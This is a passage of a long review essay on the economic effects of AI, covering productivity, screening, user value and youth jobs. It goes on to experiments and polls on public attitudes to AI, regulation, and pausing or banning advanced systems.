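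GitHub's public projects leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double the number of pull requests accepted into its products. The order alone had almost no effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they gained practice, until the company reached the target in the tenth month. The extra changes were larger than before, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

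The number of changes each reviewer had to check doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than people did. Extra working days may account for up to a fifth of the increase in output, whereas Musk predicts more free time. The study by He and colleagues measures output only as far as accepted pull requests, about halfway down the table, so it is unclear whether the company's customers received twice as much. The tools were also not assigned at random.

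### Health

Americans are more hopeful about AI in medicine than in most other areas, and one of the most solid measurements of a benefit comes from breast screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

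Patients can benefit from AI in cancer screening without using an AI product themselves, and they may never know it was involved. Most women in the trial got a clear result, as they would have without AI, and a woman whose tumour the software flagged will probably thank her doctor. Benefits like this can accumulate for years without changing many answers in a poll, so public coolness towards AI does not prove that it has delivered nothing. The trial improved the reading of an existing test, which is a long way from what Hassabis described.

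### What users would accept to give AI up

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss much of what users gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that gain in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each offer, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

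In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen reports an updated value of $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, because value per user fell slightly.

Furman puts 2.5% of US GDP at about $840 billion, so his 0.6% is roughly $200 billion. Chatbots may be worth nearly as much to their users as the whole AI boom has added to measured output. This doesn't necessarily contradict his weak productivity figures, since GDP leaves out most of the value of free products.

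The benefit is very uneven, however. The median was only $11.40, so half of users would give up AI for a month for that amount or less. Another 12% refused even $500. The average caps their value at $500, so they contribute $60 (0.12 × $500) of the $124.50 average. About one user in eight therefore accounts for nearly half of the measured benefit. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high value, followed by use at work, while income mattered little.

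The total may also be too high. About a quarter of the users surveyed had a paid subscription, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that 56% of adults use generative AI. Together, these figures imply that about 14% of adults have a paid subscription. Using card payments, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that 2.9% of 174 million US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers buy some subscriptions, which would not show up on people's own cards. But the survey's respondents came from an online panel and are probably keener on AI than most users. The survey's researchers also point out that the total could be too low, because losing AI for a year could hurt more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

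The University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026) reports that British consumers spent almost nothing on AI in early 2023.

These results add to the evidence against the simplest version of the disappointment explanation. They also suggest why the gain has produced so little goodwill. The typical user would give up the tool in return for $11 a month, and a benefit that small cannot do much to offset the fear of losing a job.

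### Jobs: wrong, early or answering a different question

The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and only 5% expect more jobs. McClain and Park found that the share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 63%.

Changes in employment so far have been much milder, except among the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company for US employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, where AI could do or assist with most of the tasks. In less exposed occupations, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was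 therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no such gap among experienced workers, and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, and less through dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

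The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widespread, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, examined an earlier version of the study and concluded that the pattern was probably not an early effect of AI. Since then the gap has widened from 15% to 19%, well after US interest rates peaked, and it persists when the researchers exclude technology firms. This weakens some of the rival explanations, but education may still explain part of the gap.

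French evidence is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and says that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

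The Canadian evidence looks different. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers a study by Statistics Canada, the national statistics office. Canadian employers also cut youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November 2026 Head Topics report on the same study. A weak job market for young people in general would produce that pattern, and may also explain part of the American and French results.

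If the 71% mean that AI has already reduced the number of jobs, they are wrong on present evidence. But their forecast runs to 2046, so nobody can check it yet. Amodei's warning is easier to check. The American gap grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when his five-year period ends. That would be a serious loss, but less than the half he warned of. The comparison is rough because the gap measures young workers in jobs exposed to AI against their peers, and AI may not improve at a steady pace.

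Some people may also be answering a slightly different question from the one economists study. In France, fewer young people are starting permanent jobs while total employment holds up. An economist would see no change in the number of jobs, but a graduate who has sent out two hundred applications would say there are fewer, and Pew's question has no answer that better describes the graduate's experience. The steep rise among young adults in Pew's survey fits this reading.

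People also seem less worried about their own prospects than about the country's. Among AI users in the survey of what people would accept to give up AI, only 20% thought automation very or somewhat likely, and 64% thought it unlikely. The question appears to have been about their own jobs. Even for a sample keen on AI, 20% is far below 71%. This suggests that many people believe a forecast about the country that they don't apply to themselves.

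On balance, the public's anxiety seems early more than wrong, and young adults have the most evidence for theirs. Experts are more hopeful partly because they think about the tasks that AI improves. The data on those tasks support their hope but provide much less evidence about who will be hired.

### Costs people can see, and who has gained

The gains from AI often reach people as a free service or a better reading of a scan, while several of the costs reach them as higher prices. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) write that demand from AI companies has pushed up the cost of memory chips, and that consumers are now paying more for electronics as a result. Carollo and colleagues think the boom has raised prices enough to increase headline inflation. Electricity is the other obvious cost, and worries about bills are a leading reason for opposing local data centres. Power projects are also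 one of the few things besides data centres that Americans are building more of. Furman calculates that spending on them rose by 6% in a year, while spending on other commercial and public buildings fell by 13%. He adds that because the economy was already near full employment, the boom also raises interest rates, which makes housing harder to finance.

Junk, including the apps that nobody opens, burdens people every day, but economists rarely put a price on it. Demirer and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers therefore have to sort through more books to find a good one. Another pair of researchers found that a flood of new images on a stock image marketplace crowded out existing sellers.

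People cannot switch off some AI features. Software has become more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues suspect that added AI features are part of the reason, so some customers may be paying for AI they never asked for. Estimates of what AI is worth to users account poorly for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI is now built into search results and customer service, where respondents may forget to count it, and treat this as a reason why its true value could be higher. But they only ask how much money people would accept to give up AI, so their method cannot record that someone would pay to be rid of it.

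The gains have gone first to investors. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Krugman (2026) concludes in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* that AI enriches a few people and creates hardly any jobs. He points out that employment in the industry category that includes data centres has fallen since 2022.

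Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that Krugman looked in the wrong place. Construction employment has grown since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need, and builders' real wages have risen. Furman's estimates suggest that both are partly right. The estimated fall in unemployment of 0.3 percentage points is about half a million people in a US labour force of some 170 million, which is more than "hardly any". But about two-thirds of that fall comes from the stock market, and could be reversed if the market drops. The buildout accounts for 0.1 points, a modest effect for one of the largest investment booms in the country's history.

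Users have gained too, and competition may protect their share. Egan and colleagues found that people switch readily between AI services and are very sensitive to price, which should stop any one company from charging much more. Customers of other companies that use AI may gain less. In Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*, more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees said in early 2026 that they used generative AI. They expect larger productivity gains and moderate job losses over the next three years, but no significant cuts to their prices. If they are right, little of the benefit will reach their customers, and the rest will go to owners or to the workers who remain.

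So far, age divides the winners from the losers more clearly than income does. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, and their numbers have grown in occupations where AI assists people. Older users also put a higher price on AI tools than younger users do, even after researchers adjust for how often they use them. The workers whom employers have stopped hiring are young. In Pew's surveys since 2023, concern about AI has fallen among people aged 50 to 64 and risen among adults under 30. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if people were judging AI by how it has affected them, though the generations differ in many other ways.

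## Experiments on what changes people's views of AI

People who use AI tend to think better of it, even after researchers control for other differences. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) reports that among American adults surveyed in August 2024, users of generative AI had about 42% lower odds of giving a more negative answer about AI's impact than non-users of similar age, education, income and politics. But people who are already hopeful about AI may be more willing to try it.

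Random assignment avoids this problem. When researchers randomly choose who gets a chatbot, a news story or a scientific finding, the groups start out alike apart from chance, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards comes from what they received. If people are anxious because they expect AI to cause harm, credible evidence about harm should change how much they worry. If they are anxious because AI has disappointed them, time with a useful tool should reduce the worry. If they distrust technology in general, neither should have much effect.

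One frightening headline can change a person's general mood about AI, so it matters whether their other views change too. Someone who reads about runaway AI and then also expects more bias and layoffs is probably reacting with general gloom, while someone who changes their mind only about runaway AI has taken in that particular claim.

### Evidence about jobs

In an early experiment run in Germany and the United States shortly before ChatGPT came out, Arntz, Blesse and Dörrenberg (2022, *The End of Work is Near, Isn’t It*) gave randomly chosen respondents scientific evidence that automation has no net effect on the number of jobs. On average, this reduced their concern.

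The same survey also gives some support to the general-distrust explanation, because fear of automation was closely related to people's trust in government, especially in the US. So distrust may make people readier to believe that machines will take jobs, but the average respondent was still influenced by evidence, which fixed distrust would not explain.

In a 2024 version, *The End of Work Feels Near*, most respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Most people know the national job market only secondhand, which may be why evidence about it could shift their views. Their responses depended on what they already believed about the future of work, and the evidence sometimes moved policy preferences in opposite directions.

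The evidence that reassured people in 2022 was about older forms of automation. An accurate summary today would have to include payroll records, which show that young Americans are losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that there is no widespread loss of jobs. Such a summary would probably reassure a 50-year-old accountant but alarm a new graduate.

Alarming forecasts do not always alarm people either, as the UC Merced experiment showed. The researchers suspected that participants doubted the nearer dates for automation. If so, participants were judging the message and not just reacting to its tone.

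### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of warnings about human extinction often object that these warnings distract the public from harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from an opt-in platform. Two experiments used only Americans, and half the participants in the third were British. Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival, about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across the treatment groups.

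The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On the 10-point scale that Hoes and Gilardi used in June, the rise was 0.31, which they could not distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few will look true by chance.

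Reading about threats to human survival had little effect on how people saw AI's immediate harms. In February, those readers rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, but in June the rise was 0.12 points and not clear after the same correction. In May, readers expected immediate harms to matter less, but this result did not recur in June. People in the June experiment thought everyday harms more likely than catastrophe, whether or not they had read about catastrophe.

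This is evidence against a diffuse mood, because people mostly updated the belief that the headlines were about. But we can learn little from the experiments about lasting opinion, because participants answered in the same survey in which they read the headlines, and the researchers barred anyone who had taken part in one experiment from the later ones. A shift of a quarter of a step would be large if it lasted, given how often such headlines appear, but almost nothing if it faded within days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, adds that regulators and funders might still get distracted even if individual readers do not.

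### Trying the tools

The best experimental support for the disappointment explanation comes from *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), in which a randomly chosen part of a near-representative sample of 1,041 working-age UK adults used generative AI. Those who used it had a better opinion of it than the others and felt no more at risk from it, but they were also more in favour of progressive social policy.

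These results are easier to reconcile if people worry about others as well as themselves. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* quotes Haslberger as saying that self-interest is powerful but people "also consider other factors". For example, someone can enjoy using a chatbot and feel secure in their own job, but still conclude that other people will need help.

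The experiment took place in mid-2023, when most workplaces had barely begun to use these tools. According to the St.Gallen account, people may feel more at risk as AI gets more powerful. A recent survey, *What is Work For* (2026), suggests that this may be happening in some places. In Denmark and especially India, people who actively use AI at work see their own jobs as more exposed, by 0.28 standard deviations, and society as less threatened, by 0.17. The survey didn't assign workers to use AI, so they may feel more exposed because employers introduced it first in the jobs it can most easily do.

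If trying AI improves people's opinion of it, worry should have fallen as use spread, but it did not in Pew's surveys. The improvement may fade, or it may come mostly from first use. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a small field study of software developers, points to first use. It reports that 12 of 22 participants said using AI during the study had affected their view of it, and that these 12 had used it less beforehand and were less skilled with it. Most people who were curious about AI have tried it by now. People's opinion of the tool can also improve without much change in their worry about its effects, as in Palm and colleagues' survey.

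Training seems to make students more comfortable with AI, but the evidence is weaker. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) describes a short lab that taught computing students to use AI in their courses. Afterwards, the students reported being more comfortable using it for several kinds of academic work, though they did not use it more often for graded homework and programming projects. The study compared the same students before and after the lab, so anything else they did or heard about AI in between could explain the change.

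### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

Growing use of AI does not necessarily mean that people approve of it, and an experiment on social media shows why. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Each student named the lowest payment they would accept to switch off an account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and only students whose answers suggested they would accept it could receive it. A student who exaggerated therefore risked missing an offer they would have liked.

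The researchers then asked how much a student would need to be paid if the other participants at the same university were also being asked to switch off. Finally, they asked what a student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants there to switch off together. The table shows the average sums for four weeks.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to switch off alone | $55 | $47 |
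| Payment users need when others are also asked to switch off | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to switch off | $24 | $6 |
| Amount all participants, including non-users, would pay for everyone to switch off | $43 | $9 |

A student may want $55 to stop using TikTok, but the average user would pay $24 for nobody to have it, so most of the $55 reflects not wanting to be the only one left out. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of them gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" (in their earlier work, "collective trap") for a product that people use because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

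The students may just have disliked big technology companies, which would bring the result closer to general distrust. A 2023 draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this by repeating the exercise with map apps, which also come from big companies but have little social side. Students placed a large positive value on having maps, even when the choice was about everyone. When asked directly, only 5% said they would rather live without map apps, compared with 57% of all participants for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

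The monetary valuations and the direct answers do not match perfectly. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on everyone having it for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a month without it, not a permanent end to it. The Instagram result is fairly close to zero, and the participants were all college students, who may feel social pressure more strongly than older people.

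The closest test for AI is in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, where Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers, mostly to see what they would pay for their child to have a three-month AI subscription worth $60. All parents in the main experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students use it. A randomly chosen half also read about a field experiment in which pupils with access to a chatbot later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning without it.

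Parents who read the warning went from expecting AI to improve reasoning skills to expecting it to damage them, and ended up about 0.4 standard deviations more pessimistic than the other parents. Of those who read it, 57% would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% in the control group. The warning had almost no effect on what parents would pay for the subscription, but they would pay $1.83 more for each additional 10 percentage points of teenagers in their state who used AI, or about $11 more if 80% used it than if 20% did.

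Homework shows how a parent can sensibly buy a child an AI subscription and also vote to ban AI for homework. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pupil who uses AI loses three units of learning but gains an advantage in class rank worth five units, either by moving ahead of classmates who don't use it or by not falling behind those who do. Each pupil is then two units better off using AI, whatever the others do. But if they all use it, nobody's rank changes and each has lost three units.

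The parents' experiments also show that people respond to evidence about AI, but the evidence, though accurate, was partial. The study that parents read about had also tested an AI tutor that guided pupils through problems without giving the answers, which did little or no harm to later learning. Parents told about both versions might have preferred better software to a ban. The researchers excluded the half of potential participants who failed a question about how the payments worked, so the results describe unusually careful respondents.

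The trap applies to some uses of AI more than others. Pupils compete for grades, and colleagues may compete for promotion, but a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses nothing when a neighbour does the same. The question about a ban was also hypothetical, so no parent had to pay for a world without AI. Without the warning, only a minority wanted a ban.

The trap does affect how to interpret estimates of AI's value to its users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the average user would need $124.50 to give up AI for a month. Like the $55 for TikTok, this figure assumes that everyone else keeps using the product. Part of the sum would therefore compensate someone whose colleagues all write reports with AI for falling behind them, but probably none of it would do so for someone who uses AI to translate a grandmother's letters. Nobody knows how much of the total is compensation for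 falling behind.

### What people want rules to do

People who can't escape a product by refusing it may want rules for everyone. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) measured what kind of rules people prefer. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, through online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

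Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A proposal could aim to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Because the features were combined at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen, averaged over the others.

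A safety goal raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points compared with an innovation goal. Government rules added about three points compared with company rules, as did international rules compared with national ones. The 12 points understate the preference for safety when the two goals compete, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of pairs. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 12.5 ÷ 0.57, or 22 points, which means that people chose safety about 61% of the time.

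Results differed widely between countries. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen, and marks estimates that are too close to zero to count.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | No clear difference |
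| South Africa | +14 | No clear difference | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | No clear difference | No clear difference | +5 |
| China | No clear difference | +10 | −4 |

People therefore clearly preferred safety in the three richest countries, but the preference was doubtful in China and India. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. Left-right ideology made little difference. People with high education, high income and professional jobs still preferred safety, but by 8.5 points less than people with none of these. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The result fits the expected-harm explanation if such people expect AI to harm them less.

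Safety added about 12 points in the workplace and in policing, and 14 in war. Someone weighing each use separately would probably want much more caution for weapons than for office software, so part of the preference looks like a general attitude to AI rather than a judgment about each use.

About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them which answers to tick, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. The exercise was also abstract, since nobody had to give up a particular product or pay more for a safer one.

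Before the comparisons, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They then looked at which people agreed most. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and its results are correlations because nobody can assign trust or fear at random. The figures below are the differences in points between people with high and low levels of each attitude, holding age, education, income, country and other attitudes constant.

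| Attitude | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk more than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Knows basic facts about AI | +0.26 |
| Trusts technology firms | +0.13, not clearly different from zero |
| Trusts the government | +0.12, not clearly different from zero |

The estimate suggests that people who trust technology firms want slightly more rules, whereas they should want fewer if distrust of companies lay behind the demand for rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg instead considered only whether someone agreed at all, people who trusted the firms were more likely to agree, by a margin that chance does not easily explain.

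With nothing held constant, support for regulation has a correlation of only 0.04 with trust in technology firms and 0.06 with trust in government. Both are close to zero and neither suggests that distrust increases support for regulation, though pooling seven countries may hide opposite patterns within them. Holding perceived risk constant could hide an effect of distrust, because people who distrust technology firms also tend to see AI as risky (the correlation between trust and perceived risk is −0.37). Distrust could therefore lead people to want more rules by making AI look dangerous, and comparing people who see the same amount of risk would miss this. Perceived risk itself has a correlation of only 0.11 with support for regulation, and everything the researchers measured explained just 15% of the differences between people.

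The evidence suggests that general distrust alone does not explain the demand for rules, though it may be one reason people feel that AI is risky. Distrust plays a larger part in a 2023 American survey. *Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* (2025), which reports the survey, found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions, including slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who trusted the government were more in favour of regulation, so general distrust would make people more willing to restrict the companies but less willing to let the state do it.

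The two surveys also asked about different policies. Even someone who trusts Google can agree that AI "requires regulation", as they might say of aircraft or medicines, but a ban would stop the companies from building what they want. Distrust of companies may therefore have little effect on whether people want rules, and more on how strict they want them to be.

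## Support for slowing or pausing AI

People who want strict rules for AI may have safety tests, a slowdown, a pause or a ban in mind. A slowdown means developing AI less quickly, a pause means stopping for a time or until some condition is met, and a ban means not building a given kind of system at all. American polls find majorities for some version of each. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts dozens of polls as support for "aggressive regulation or prohibition". But regulation and prohibition are different policies, and when a pollster makes voters choose between them, most choose regulation.

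### From "too fast" to a ban

The mildest question about slowing AI is whether it is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report answers from probability samples of Americans polled in 2026. AP-NORC is a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. YouGov asks its opt-in panel much the same question in polls for The Economist. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that made people choose between slow, careful development and speed.

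Most polls on pausing or banning AI come from groups with an interest in the answer. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* is an exception, because the polling company paid for the survey itself. Its 1,509 respondents came from a panel recruited partly by random mailings and text messages and partly by targeting people online. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tight control of advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels. The table orders the demands from mildest to strongest and gives results in percentages.

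| What people judged | Agree | Other answers | Pollster or outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63 | 19 about right, 2 too slowly, 16 unsure | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 64 | 27 about right, 8 too slow | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast | 71 | 2 too slow | YouGov, early May 2026 |
| Companies should go slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77 | 23 prefer speed, even with mistakes | Axios, 2025 |
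| Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger rules are in place | 67 | 16 oppose, 17 unsure | Verasight, July–August 2025 |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64 | – | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, rather than no regulation | 63 | 17 no regulation, 20 unsure | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
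| Ban on systems more powerful than today's, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21 | 66 standards, 13 unsure | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Expert-level AI should never be developed | 17 | 40 halt until controllable and safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |

The two probability samples, taken seven months apart, gave almost the same result on speed. AP-NORC recorded hardly anyone as unsure, and the undecided seem to have chosen "about right" or "too slow" instead of "too fast". YouGov got 65% at the end of May, three weeks after getting 71% on a similar but not identical question, so differences of a few points mean little. Support for a slowdown has not obviously grown since the first polls after ChatGPT. In August 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute preferred slowing AI down.

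People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy. According to Public Citizen's list, Ipsos found in March 2026 that 66% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. At least 42% therefore agreed with both (66 + 76 − 100). That is a sensible position for anyone who wants AI development to slow but would lose out by slowing down alone, like the parents who bought their children a subscription they would rather nobody had. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded from the network's September poll that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

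The Verasight question makes a pause easy to accept. It begins "Some experts have proposed", and the pause it describes ends once stronger regulations are in place, which most people want anyway. Even so, 36% were strongly in favour and only 5% strongly opposed. The Future of Life Institute, which had a campaign to promote, found 64% support for an immediate pause. This was slightly less than Verasight found, so the institute's sponsorship probably does not explain the majority. Both surveys are more than a year old.

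Polls also find majority support for banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an early YouGov poll that the AI Policy Institute paid for. In September 2026, the progressive news outlet Common Dreams reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) on support for a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the 68% doesn't measure support for the ban alone. A month later, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

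The last rows of the table show how conditional this support is. The AI Policy Institute's "ban" is closer to a pause, because it would last until research proves the systems safe. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to it by 45. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That condition is an important part of the statement, which mentions no downsides to waiting.

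Support for banning particular uses of AI is stronger than opposition to creating it at all. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and that 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of people favoured a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, after being given arguments on both sides. Support was 81% in 2024.

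### What the support rests on

In an AP-NORC poll on what government should aim for, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said this about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. About half gave promoting innovation a high rating, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

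ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) asked a probability sample which dangers were a high risk. Hacking ranked first at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to decide things without AI (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%). The Future of Life Institute got a different order, with most support for reasons about extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. But it had first explained what "superhuman AI" means, and people who have just read about such systems will naturally think about losing control of them.

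Quinnipiac University found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, more than twice the share who called extinction a high risk. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people worry much more about humans using AI to hurt others. In a YouGov survey, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. Most support for delay must therefore come from people who expect something well short of extinction.

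These answers fit the expected-harm explanation, but the pollsters wrote the lists of dangers, so respondents couldn't choose "it hasn't done much for me". ABC's question about benefits comes closer to measuring that view. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, although about half of adults already use chatbots.

*Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* tested several of these motives together in mid-2023. The researchers asked 1,099 Americans to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about slowing AI and three about banning it. The bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines. Average support was 4.8 for a slowdown and 4.7 for bans, where 4 is neutral. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, and people who backed one usually backed the other (a correlation of 0.64).

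The researchers measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed when one attitude rose by one standard deviation, with the other attitudes and respondents' age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI held constant.

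| | Slowdown | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |

Before the researchers added perceived risk, trust in the companies had larger effects, at −0.27 on support for a slowdown and −0.11 on support for a ban. About half of the first effect and all of the second therefore overlap with perceived risk. A single survey can't show whether distrust causes people to see AI as dangerous or the reverse, but either way distrust alone accounts for little of the support for a ban.

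This comparison favors perceived risk because the questions about it resemble the questions about policy. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Average support for regulation that slows AI was 4.90, so consistent answers would have put average opposition at 8 − 4.90, or 3.10. It was 3.40, a difference too small to explain an effect of half a standard deviation. Personal background explained only 6–8% of the differences between people, while the full set of attitudes explained 46%.

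#### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development than over rules for it. In YouGov's late-May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% and 54% did. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain. Some Republicans may have followed him, although different samples could account for part of the change. In June, the AI Policy Institute found the parties only five points apart on mandatory safety standards, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both wanted human control and protection for workers.

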